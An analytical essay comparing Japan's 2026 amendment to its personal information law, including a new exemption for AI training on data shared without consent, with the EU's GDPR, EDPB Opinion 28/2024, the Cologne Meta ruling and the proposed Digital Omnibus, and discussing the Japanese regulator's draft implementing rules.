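Before the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issued its opinion, regulators disagreed about whether a model holds personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority had argued in July 2024 that a language model does not, since it contains only fragments of words and the relationships between them. The EDPB decided that the answer depends on the model. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if someone is very unlikely to be able to extract training data about a person from it, and ordinary use is very unlikely to produce such data, even by accident. Regulators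 have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

A developer that claims its model is anonymous must support the claim with documents. The EDPB expects regulators to examine how the developer chose its sources, what it removed, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted known attacks, including extraction and membership inference. The Japanese government declined to require similar testing in advance, although European regulators also usually see the evidence only when they ask for it.

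The EDPB's standard for models is stricter than Japan's, but failing it has milder consequences. In Europe, a model that still contains personal data may be lawful, but the GDPR continues to apply to it, and people keep their rights under that law. In Japan, the developer may lose the exemption unless it took the reasonable technical measures that the government described to the Diet.

The opinion also covers models built on unlawfully obtained data. A regulator can order the developer to delete the dataset or, if necessary, the model. A company that deploys someone else's model should check how the developer made it. But if the developer has truly anonymised the model, the developer's earlier breach doesn't make later use of the model unlawful.

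The EDPB accepted that developers can rely on legitimate interests and suggested measures that could help those interests outweigh the rights and interests of the people whose data they use. For example, a developer could leave a reasonable gap between collecting data and using it, so that people have time to object, or let them opt out without giving reasons. The opinion does not analyse Article 9, so it left the harder problem of sensitive data unresolved.

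### Meta and the Cologne court

In 2024, Meta planned to train its AI on public posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, and Meta paused the plan at the Irish regulator's request. In spring 2025, Meta announced that training would start on 27 May. The consumer organisation for North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training.

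The court refused on 23 May 2025. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest, that the company could not achieve the same result with fully anonymised data, and that its interest outweighed the users'. The court counted in Meta's favour that the company would use only posts that search engines could already find, that it had told users in advance, and that they could object or make their posts private. Meta had also said that the training data would not contain direct identifiers such as full names and email addresses.

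The court treated sensitive data that users had posted publicly about themselves as manifestly public. For posts about other people, it drew on the search engine case and held that the prohibition takes effect when the person concerned asks for removal, so the woman whose neighbour mentioned her diabetes would have to find out about the post and ask for removal.

This decision is the best European precedent for developers, but it has weaknesses. The court ruled within days, in interim proceedings, and did not refer the question to the Court of Justice. Its treatment of other people's health data is hard to reconcile with the 2023 judgment on mixed datasets. The case also involved a company that could notify its own users and give them an objection form. A developer that crawls other companies' websites has no such relationship with the people whose data it collects.

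European regulators have allowed some AI training on personal data without consent, but with limits. The Irish authority took X to court in August 2024, and X agreed to stop using certain posts by European users to train its chatbot Grok. In 2025 the same authority did not intervene against Meta's AI training, after Meta had improved its notices and its objection form. In June 2025 the French regulator, CNIL, issued guidance that accepted scraping on the basis of legitimate interests but told developers to exclude sites such as health forums and to delete irrelevant data immediately. Japan's PPC had made much the same requests to OpenAI in 2023.

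### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to train, test and validate AI, as Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains. The article would also cover running the finished system. The Commission's version kept the balancing test and gave people an unconditional right to object.

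A new Article 9(2)(k) would cover leftover sensitive data. A developer would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any that it found. If removing the data took disproportionate effort, the developer could keep it but would have to stop the model from revealing it. This resembles Watanabe's (渡邉) advice on filtering under the Japanese exemption.

The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor supported the clause on legitimate interests in February 2026, provided the EU added safeguards. The member states, who negotiate in the Council of the EU, removed it in a draft of 15 April, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In June Denmark complained that little real simplification for AI was left, in the Council's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026). Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands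 the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argued for adopting both AI provisions.

Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July and brought the clause back in September as Article 88bis. The leaked draft left out the Commission's safeguards on children, data minimisation, transparency and the right to object, according to *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by the European teachers' unions (ETUCE). Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the presidency's draft of 2 October restored a right to object after several countries had asked for it.

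The Council adopted its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Germany had delayed an earlier vote so that it could propose exempting some companies from the GDPR altogether, and it also objected to parts of the package that concern cookies, so its vote was not a call for stricter rules on AI.

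noyb (2026) objects in *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation”* that the text would make almost any use of personal data lawful in the context of AI, including the use of data that people entered decades ago and data about people who were never customers of the company using it. The group adds that the safeguards in the text only refer to duties that would apply anyway.

noyb's second point seems right. The reference to Article 21 gives people the ordinary right to object, for which they need reasons of their own, whereas the Commission had proposed an unconditional one. Its first point depends on how courts would apply the balancing test. The legal basis would still be Article 6, as Rudl notes, so a person could argue that her interests outweigh the company's. But a judge might take the new article as a sign that lawmakers had already decided the question for most AI projects.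 EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, by a network of digital rights groups, makes this more careful version of the argument.

Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR has so far avoided rules for particular technologies, because lawmakers would otherwise have to update it for each new technology. Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the lawyer Lokke Moerel argued the Commission's AI provisions would create more problems than they solved.

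The Council also kept an exception for sensitive data in AI training and added safeguards, according to White. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a presidency draft from May that would have excluded data companies collect through users' prompts.

None of this is law as of December 2026. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and must do so before it can start negotiating with the Council. Its two lead negotiators are working through more than 1,500 amendments and openly disagree. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, says she will not compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla of the centre-right wants real deregulation. In June 2026 the Parliament approved a separate package that simplifies the AI Act but leaves these GDPR provisions for later. Until the Parliament and the Council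 agree, developers have to work with the existing GDPR, Opinion 28/2024 and the Cologne decision.

### The same facts under both laws

Two cases show how the systems differ. In one, a developer crawls public pages to train a language model and collects the neighbour's post about diabetes. In the other, the retailer gives a developer the purchase records of 100,000 loyalty-card members to train a forecasting model that the developer will own.

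| | Japan, once the exemption starts | EU, under the present GDPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Scraping the forum post** | Allowed | Uncertain; allowed on the Cologne court's reasoning |
| Condition | Public page, statistical processing only, notice published first | Legitimate interests test, plus an answer to Article 9 |
| What the woman can do | Complain to the PPC; demand deletion if the developer broke the rules | Object, ask for access or deletion, complain to a regulator, sue for damages |
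| **Sharing the purchase records** | Allowed | Often allowed |
| Condition | Statistical processing only, two notices, an agreement | Legal basis for both companies, compatible purpose, information to customers |
| What a customer can do | Look for the notices; demand that sharing stop if it was unlawful | Object before or after the transfer, and use the same rights as above |

Japanese law will be clearer and more permissive about the forum post than EU law. A developer in Tokyo will know that it may collect the post if it follows the rules, while one in Paris has to rely on an interim judgment from a German regional court. If the omnibus passes in roughly its present form, the Paris developer will gain an express exception for sensitive data that it tried to avoid collecting. The remaining difference would be that the woman could object in Paris but not in Tokyo.

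In the purchase records example, EU and Japanese law differ less than the usual contrast between a strict Europe and a lenient Japan suggests, because the European retailer may not need consent either. It would have to tell its customers about the sharing and stop for those who object with good reason, which is more work than posting a notice on its website. However, the GDPR does not limit the developer to general findings. If the developer passed the balancing test, it could also score each customer, which the Japanese exemption forbids.

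The Court of Justice held in September 2025 that pseudonymised data, such as records with the names removed, might not be personal data for a recipient that has no realistic way of identifying anyone, even if the sender still can. So the European developer could sometimes receive such records without having to apply the GDPR to them, although the retailer would still have to comply when it sent them. Under Japanese law, the test is instead whether the sender can identify people.

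The Japanese exemption goes much further than EU law on medical records. In the EU, the pharmacy chain from the earlier example would need explicit consent or a specific law, such as Germany's, before it gave a developer its customers' prescriptions. The omnibus would not change that, since a prescription database is collected deliberately.

In the EU, public bodies will instead issue permits for secondary uses of health records, including training AI, under the European Health Data Space, a regulation adopted in 2025. Companies will work on anonymised or pseudonymised records in a secure environment, and patients will be able to opt out. These rules meet much of what Japan's medical associations asked for, and most of them apply from March 2029.

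Europeans also have better ways to enforce the rules. Fines can be much higher than in Japan, and consumer organisations can sue on behalf of many people, as one did in Cologne. Japanese consumer organisations still cannot do this under the APPI.

### Are Japan and Europe moving in opposite directions?

Even before Japan's 2026 amendment, the European Union did not require consent for most AI training. Japan did require it for sharing data with third parties and for acquiring sensitive information, and the amendment removes that requirement for one class of uses. It is therefore wrong to describe Japan as abandoning consent while Europe defends it. Nakazaki argues that asking whether Japan is moving closer to Europe is less useful than asking which Japanese rules have loosened and which have tightened.

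Japan and the EU are both now trying to make it easier to train AI on personal data without individuals' consent. Katsuya Uga told BUSINESS LAWYERS on 28 May 2026 that the omnibus was a sign that the EU, too, was moving to justify the use of data for AI. The Council had by then deleted the clause on legitimate interests, which gave some support to the claim that Japan and the EU were moving in opposite directions. The Council's October vote removed most of that support, but the claim could become plausible again if the Parliament insists on Kaljurand's position.

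Japan restricts what a company may produce and gives individuals almost no say. The Council's text covers operating AI systems as well as training them, so it would put no comparable limit on the product, but it keeps a right to object. Someone who worries about profiling may prefer Japan's limit, but Europe gives more protection to someone who doesn't want to be in the training data, at least if they find out in time to object.

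### European data in Japan

On 23 January 2019 the European Commission decided that Japan's private sector protects personal data adequately. *Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo, 2026) describes such a decision as a finding that another country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to EU law. Companies in the EU can then send data to that country without special contracts. Japan's privacy regulator, the PPC, recognised the EU in return on the same day.

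The APPI alone was not enough to satisfy the Commission, so the PPC issued binding Supplementary Rules for data that arrives under the decision. Japanese companies have to follow them on top of the Act and its guidelines, as the PPC's secretariat noted in April 2025. They apply to data from the UK as well. Among other things:

- A company must treat data on sex life, sexual orientation and trade union membership as sensitive information, although the APPI's own list omits them.
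- It must keep to the purpose for which it received the data from Europe.
- It can't send the data on to a third country merely because the recipient holds an international privacy certificate. It needs consent, a country with recognised protection, or a binding arrangement such as a contract.
- It may use pseudonymised European data only for statistical purposes, and not to support decisions about anyone in particular.

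The PPC added the last rule in 2023, in response to the 2020 amendment.

**Can a company use European data under the exemption?** Suppose a French hotel group sends its guest list to its subsidiary in Kyoto to manage bookings, and the subsidiary wants to give the list to an AI developer. The exemption lifts the APPI's own limit on the purposes data can be used for, but the Supplementary Rules restrict the subsidiary to managing bookings. It is unsettled how the exemption and the Rules interact.

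The better argument is that the Supplementary Rules still apply, because Japan wrote them to add protection beyond the Act and the EU's decision depends on them. The subsidiary could argue that an Act of the Diet outranks a regulator's rules, but until the PPC says otherwise, it should leave its French guests' records out of any file it shares under the exemption. It will need to know which records came from France, which may be difficult if it has merged them with its own.

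The Supplementary Rules do not cover data that a Japanese developer collects directly, such as a French blog that its crawler downloads. The APPI's ordinary rules, including the exemption, apply to that data. The GDPR may apply too, if the developer offers services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there.

### The next review

The Commission has to review each adequacy decision at least every four years. It completed its first review of Japan in April 2023 with a positive result, so the next is due around 2027, before the exemption has to take effect. It can also amend, suspend or repeal a decision at any time.

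In November 2026, the EDPB adopted a statement on a recent review of South Korea. The statement dealt mainly with changes to Korean data protection law, according to CNIL's *Actualité du CEPD*. Japan's 2026 amendment is therefore likely to get the same attention.

The Commission could object to several features of the exemption. Companies can share named medical histories with any business that meets the conditions, no one weighs the individual's interests in a particular case, and people have no right to object. However, the GDPR also favours statistical uses, and Japan has added fines, stronger orders and rules on children's data that the Commission will probably welcome. The Commission also approved Korea's law in 2021, even though that law already let companies use data for statistics and research without consent. But Korean companies have to pseudonymise the data first, and Japan's exemption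 has no such general duty.

Japan seems unlikely to lose the decision altogether. In 2023 the two sides dealt with a similar problem by adding a rule for European data, and they could do so again, for example by requiring companies to pseudonymise such data before sharing it under the exemption. The hotel's French guests would then have a protection that Japanese guests in the same database lack.

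## Writing the detailed rules, July to December 2026

The government promulgated the Act on 17 July 2026, and it takes effect in stages. Watanabe (渡邉) sets out the dates, which depend on the promulgation date.

| Date | What starts |
| --- | --- |
| 17 July 2026 | Provisions that let the government prepare the Cabinet Orders and other rules |
| 17 January 2027 | Some provisions on penalties, including the ban on lying to a company that shares data through the opt-out procedure |
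| A date the cabinet will set, no later than 16 July 2028 | The exemption, the administrative fine, and the rules on contractors and facial data |
| A separate date the cabinet will set | Provisions that have to fit with changes to other laws |

The January group also lets the authorities serve undeliverable official documents by posting them online, according to *改正個人情報保護法 情シスの対応* by Yoshida (2026), a security specialist at the IT company CloudNative.

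The cabinet could start the exemption before July 2028, but only after the PPC has written its rules. Statistical processing covers only activities that the PPC identifies as low-risk in those rules, so nothing would qualify without them.

### What developers can do until then

Until the exemption starts, the old consent rules still apply. A developer can train a model on its own customers' records within the purpose it stated, build a model for a client as a contractor, or use properly anonymised data. It can't obtain another company's customer records to train its own model without consent or one of the existing exceptions. Publishing the notice and signing the agreement described in the new Act would not lift this restriction early.

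Developers who crawl the web are in the same position as when the PPC warned OpenAI in 2023. Collecting pages about people's illnesses in 2027 and waiting until 2028 to train on them is risky, because Article 20(2) applies when the developer acquires the information, and a notice posted a year later does not obviously make the earlier collection lawful. It is safer to collect the pages again once the exemption is in force, and to do without any that have disappeared.

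The retailer with 100,000 loyalty-card members has an easier time because it already holds its records lawfully and the exemption's conditions apply to the transfer. It could presumably share records of purchases made in 2020 if it sends them after the start date.

Companies also have to decide how much to prepare before they know the details. Yoshida suggests identifying which contracts, internal rules and incident procedures will need changes, but leaving the exact wording until the PPC has finished the rules, to avoid doing the work twice. Watanabe is more worried about contractors, because the Act gives existing outsourcing contracts no transitional relief. A company with a five-year cloud contract that comes up for renewal in 2027 can't really wait for the final text. It could add a clause that requires both sides to renegotiate once the rules are published.

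### What the Diet left open

The Diet left the details to Cabinet Orders and to the PPC's binding rules and non-binding guidelines. The Cabinet Orders will set the start date, among other things.

Under the PPC's plan, Commission rules will specify which activities qualify for the exemption, what companies must publish and how, which changes to a notice count as minor, and what a foreign recipient needs to have in place. The guidelines will give examples and explain when a recipient needs the data. Cabinet Orders will add nothing of substance on the exemption. An overview table in the PPC secretariat's paper of 1 October, *政令・規則の整備に向けた基本的な考え方（案）について②* (2026), shows this division.

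The independent regulator, the PPC, will largely decide how wide the exemption is, rather than the minister who promoted it. But the test of need is the main safeguard against a provider handing over names for no reason, and the PPC intends to explain that test mostly in guidelines. A company that disagreed with the PPC's examples could argue in court that the Act itself requires less.

The PPC began this work two weeks after promulgation. Its plan of 31 July, *個人情報保護委員会の今後の取組(案)について* (2026), came with a roadmap for bringing the law into force, according to Yoshida. On 26 August the PPC considered an overview of what the orders and rules must cover, *政令・規則等で定める事項の全体像(案)について* (2026). The secretariat then began working on the content in stages.

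### The draft of 1 October

The October paper, the second instalment, covers the exemption, contractors and leaks of personal data. The PPC will deal with improper use, enforcement and the guidelines at later meetings.

The secretariat's paper is 53 pages long and is labelled "draft", according to *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data without consent* (Rijo, 2026). The secretariat puts each proposal to the commissioners as a question and in several places invites them to suggest items it has not listed. The paper gives no date for the rules to take effect. Japanese authorities normally have to publish a draft rule and take public comments before they adopt it, and this paper comes before that step.

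The table separates what the Act has already settled from what the secretariat proposed.

| Subject | Settled in the Act | Proposed in October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which activities qualify | General findings that are not about any individual, if the PPC's rules allow the activity | Only activities in an organisation with certain safeguards |
| Public notice | Both companies publish their names and the planned processing before the transfer | The details of each deal on one page that search engines can read |
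| Agreement | In writing, stating that the exemption applies | A record of the planned result, the data items and the safeguards is desirable |
| Contractors | No use beyond the client's work; fewer duties for purely mechanical work | What the contract has to contain |
| Leaks | Companies may use other measures instead of notifying people when the risk is low | Lighter reports to the PPC for small leaks; a new duty to report unlawful sharing |

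### Safeguards as part of the definition

Under the secretariat's description, work counts as statistical processing only if the organisation doing it has arrangements to:

- prevent uses of the data for other purposes
- prevent unlawful sharing
- keep the data secure and prevent anyone from restoring the original records
- delete data it no longer needs

The Act already imposes several of these duties on recipients, but including them in the definition as well could make a breach more serious. If a developer has no working safeguards, its training might not count as statistical processing. The exemption would then not cover the transfer, and the retailer would have shared personal data without consent, a breach that can lead to a fine.

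This could partly close the gap that Katsuya Uga criticised, which is that the PPC can't fine a company simply for poor security. A retailer that took payment from a developer without asking about its security might face a fine. But the government told the Diet that it had deliberately left security failures out of the fines, so the PPC may not want to use a definition to make them subject to fines. It could avoid this by asking only whether the arrangements existed when the work began, and treating later lapses as ordinary breaches of the security duty.

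The deletion requirement is a gain for the respondents who asked for one in the PPC's 2025 consultation. Under the existing Act, businesses only have to try to delete personal data they no longer need. But an AI developer can nearly always think of a reason to keep its data. The finished umbrella model doesn't use the 100,000 purchase records, but the developer may want to retrain it next year, or go back to the records if the forecasts turn out badly. If any possible retraining counted as a need, the developer would never have to delete anything. A better rule would judge need by the processing described in the public notice, so a developer that wants to keep records for retraining would have to announce it.

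**Restoring the original records** means different things for different products. Someone who publishes a table of illnesses by village can merge or hide the cells that contain only one or two people. A language model's developer would have to test whether users can extract passages of its training data. Such a test would not stop the model from inferring a woman's diabetes from her posts about food. The upper house committee asked the government to take account of inferences as well, so a rule that dealt only with restoration would meet only part of its request.

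### One public page for each deal

The Act requires a notice but leaves most of its form to the PPC. Without rules on form, a company could put the notice deep in a long privacy policy or publish it as a scanned image that search engines cannot read. The secretariat wants the notices to be published transparently and to be easy to search. As Rijo describes its proposal, the details of each exempt transfer would appear on one page that names both parties and that search engines can crawl.

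A customer could then search online for her supermarket's name and the legal term for statistical processing to find out which developers have data on her purchases, though she would have to think of looking. The Act doesn't create a register, but a newspaper or consumer group could build one by writing a program that collects every such page. The PPC could use the same method to check whether the two companies' descriptions match.

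The government would also use such a count. Watanabe reports that it told the Diet it would track the number of notices, and the number of times the PPC gives guidance, recommendations or orders, to see how the law is working. Neither figure would measure misuse directly. A low number of orders could mean that few companies misuse data or that the PPC isn't finding the ones that do. But with a complete list of notices, the PPC would at least know where to inspect.

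Companies are likely to dislike the proposal. Some objected in 2025 to naming their partners at all. The Act requires it anyway, and a searchable page would make the names easier for competitors to find. A supermarket might learn that its rival had started working with a particular forecasting firm. This is a real drawback, though a company that wants secrecy can often use entrustment instead.

The page would help less with data from the web, because a developer that crawls public pages has no provider to name. The woman whose neighbour wrote about her diabetes would need to find the forum's name in the developer's notice. If the PPC's rules required a list of sources, the developer could publish a searchable file of every site it had crawled, even if there were millions. But if the rules allowed a description such as "publicly available websites", the notice would not tell her whether the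 forum was among them.

### What the companies would write down

The Act requires a short agreement, and the secretariat considers it desirable for the two companies to also confirm and record what statistics or model the recipient plans to make, which data items it needs for that, and what safeguards it has.

Because the record is only "desirable", a company that kept none would not break the rules for that reason alone. It would be taking a risk, however, because a record made before the transfer would be a provider's best evidence of reasonable care if the recipient misused the data. Careful companies will probably treat the recommendation as an obligation, but those that most need to keep a record may ignore it, which is a reason for the binding rules to require one.

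### Contractors

The Act bans contractors from using a client's data for their own purposes. The PPC has to decide when a contractor can be exempt from most of the Act's other duties.

At present, the client has to choose a suitable contractor, sign a contract and monitor how the contractor handles the data. The contractor also has all the duties that the Act places on businesses. Under the amendment, most of those duties no longer apply if the contractor only follows instructions, but it must still keep the data secure and may not go beyond the client's work. The secretariat explains that the contract must cover every aspect of how the contractor handles the data and ensure that the client is kept informed, for example by requiring the contractor to report a leak promptly.

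The standard example of a contractor with fewer duties is a firm that types handwritten hospital questionnaires into a database, field by field. AI developers use many contractors whose work is less mechanical. Suppose a hospital that is training a model hires a company to mark tumours on CT scans. If the hospital's manual specifies which software to use, what to mark, where to store the files and when to delete them, the company might qualify for fewer duties too. If the company chooses its own software, or decides which scans to send to a second reader, it is deciding how to handle the data and probably keeps the full set of duties.

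The strict requirement to agree on every aspect should stop a contractor from claiming the relief based only on a general promise of confidentiality. It may also mean that few contractors in AI work get the relief, since clients often hire them for expertise the clients lack.

The emergency exception would let contractors act on their own judgement. A cloud company could, for instance, help rescuers find people after an earthquake without waiting for a client whose office had lost power.

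### Lighter reports for small leaks

After a reportable leak, a company now has to send the PPC a quick first report and later a full one, and notify the people affected unless that is difficult. Rijo reports that 84 percent of leak reports concern a single person. A typical case would be a pharmacy handing one customer another customer's prescription.

The secretariat proposes to let companies send in their full reports on such one-person mistakes in batches at regular intervals and, in some cases, skip the quick report. An outside body, such as a privacy organisation accredited by the PPC, would first have to check the company's procedures. For ransomware and similar attacks, the government is working towards a common form and a single place to send it, under the National Cybersecurity Office.

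These changes would reduce work for the PPC as well as for companies. The PPC's small staff will soon have to investigate cases that could lead to fines and oversee the exemption, and would gain little from reading thousands of separate reports about misdirected envelopes. The risk is that the PPC would notice patterns later. Twenty wrong prescriptions from one pharmacy in a week may point to a broken computer system, and a report at the end of the quarter would come too late to help the next customers. The outside check of procedures is meant to guard against this.

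**Notifying people** about leaks could also become less common. The Act lets a company take other measures instead if going without a notice would hardly reduce people's protection. The secretariat's example is a leak of internal customer numbers that mean nothing to whoever obtains them. A training file with customer numbers in place of names would not automatically qualify, because the purchases or diagnoses next to each number might reveal who the customer is. Watanabe says a company should consider the type of information, whether someone could match it with other data, who received it, and whether the company has got it back or confirmed its deletion. Both Diet committees asked the PPC to put the criteria into its rules so that companies could not interpret them too broadly.

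The proposal would require companies to report unlawful sharing, which would add to the reporting duty of those using the exemption. If the retailer discovers that its notice was missing on the day it sent its records, it has shared them without consent and would have to report this to the PPC. The Act also reduces the fine for a company that reports its own violation, so the PPC will have to decide whether a report required by the rules still earns the reduction. Allowing the reduction would give a discount to nearly every company that obeys the reporting rule, but refusing it would give a company that finds its own mistake less reason to come forward.

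### Security rules and a review of public bodies

On 28 October the PPC approved a draft change to its security guidelines that also bears on the exemption. The draft added examples such as multi-factor authentication, limits on administrator accounts and "zero trust", an approach in which a system checks every request, even one from inside the company's own network. The public could comment from 29 October to 27 November. Companies had sent in 830 reports of leaks through unauthorised access in the first half of October, according to *個人情報保護委、安全管理の「手法の例示」に多要素認証など追加へ* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

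Recipients of data under the exemption will have to meet the Act's security duties, so these examples suggest what the PPC will expect of a developer that holds another company's records. A developer could also protect the data in other ways.

The PPC also announced a study group on how national and local government bodies handle personal information, which is due to publish an interim report in autumn 2027. 日本時事新聞 reports in *行政の個人情報、「縦割り」の扱いを見直しへ* (2026) that the group will reconsider whether each department should keep its own data, partly with AI in mind. The amended law widens public bodies' own exception for statistics to include AI development. If departments combine their files, a single transfer under that exception could contain far more about each resident.

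Critics of the law saw the rise in cyberattacks as a reason to change direction. On 13 November, Communist members of the Diet asked the government and the PPC to put protecting data ahead of using it. According to 日本時事新聞's *共産党、「AI攻撃」で個人情報の保護優先を要求 マイナンバー制度の見直しなど5項目* (2026), their demands included stricter rules for businesses, help for small firms and victims, and a review of the national ID number system that could include abolishing it. The request dealt with leaks in general and did not mention the draft rules for the exemption, but it is relevant to them because every transfer under the exemption creates another copy of people's records that an attacker could steal.

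### Telling the government before sharing sensitive data

The government also plans to amend its 2022 economic security law in a way that could make some of these transfers harder. Organisations holding large amounts of sensitive personal data would have to notify the state before passing it to a third party. The Japanese news agency Kyodo reported the plan in October, as relayed by the Thai agency InfoQuest (2026).

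The plan covers medical histories, location data, fingerprints and facial data, genetic data, and financial transactions. Whether an organisation has to notify would depend on how much of this data it holds. Several hundred organisations, including banks and hospitals, are likely to have to do so. The government worries that hostile actors abroad could use AI to search large datasets for people to watch or blackmail, including those involved in important decisions. It is also considering letting officials decide whether a transfer may go ahead.

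Suppose a large hospital wants to use the exemption in 2028 to give a developer ten years of CT scans with diagnoses. Under the APPI, it would publish a notice, sign an agreement and send the files. The economic security plan would also require it to tell the government first and, if the government adopts screening, to wait for an answer. A town clinic would probably hold too few such scans to be covered by the plan.

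This is hard to reconcile with the government's position in the spring, when it told the Diet that it would not require prior review of transfers under the exemption. It now seems willing to accept some delay for national security that it would not accept for privacy. Unlike a privacy review, a security review would focus on whether a foreign state could obtain the scans. A careless Japanese developer with no foreign links might therefore pass easily, even though the patients would have good reason to object. Even so, the plan would address much of the concern that some Diet members raised about companies working for foreign intelligence services.

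The duty to notify the government would also apply when an organisation stores its data with an outside cloud service or data centre, so it would cover AI projects that never use the exemption. For example, a bank that uses rented servers to train a fraud detector on its own customers' transactions may not need consent for the storage, but under the plan it might have to notify the government.

Hospitals would have a strong new reason to remove names before sharing records if the duty doesn't cover pseudonymised data. The APPI amendment encourages this step but rarely requires it. If the duty does cover pseudonymised data, removing names would still protect patients but wouldn't reduce the hospital's paperwork.

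In late October, an expert panel was due to begin discussing the plan, including penalties for organisations that avoid notifying. The government aims to submit a bill to the Diet's 2027 ordinary session, so hospitals could be preparing for both laws at about the same time.

### Penalties in the AI Promotion Act

On 27 November a government panel outlined a bill that would strengthen the government's powers under the AI Promotion Act and add penalties. The bill would also require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, and *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* suggests the drafters have OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

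The reported outline concerns attacks that exploit AI. It does not change which personal data a developer may train on, so a company that met the new duty would still need consent, or the exemption, for its training data. Any effect on training would be indirect. Article 16 of the present Act already lets the government investigate AI that has harmed people's rights, which could include a chatbot that reveals patients' illnesses. If the stronger powers extend to those investigations, the government could pressure a developer whose model leaks personal information, even if the case is too small for an APPI fine. If they extend only to cyberattacks, the PPC will remain the only authority with real powers over what goes into a model.
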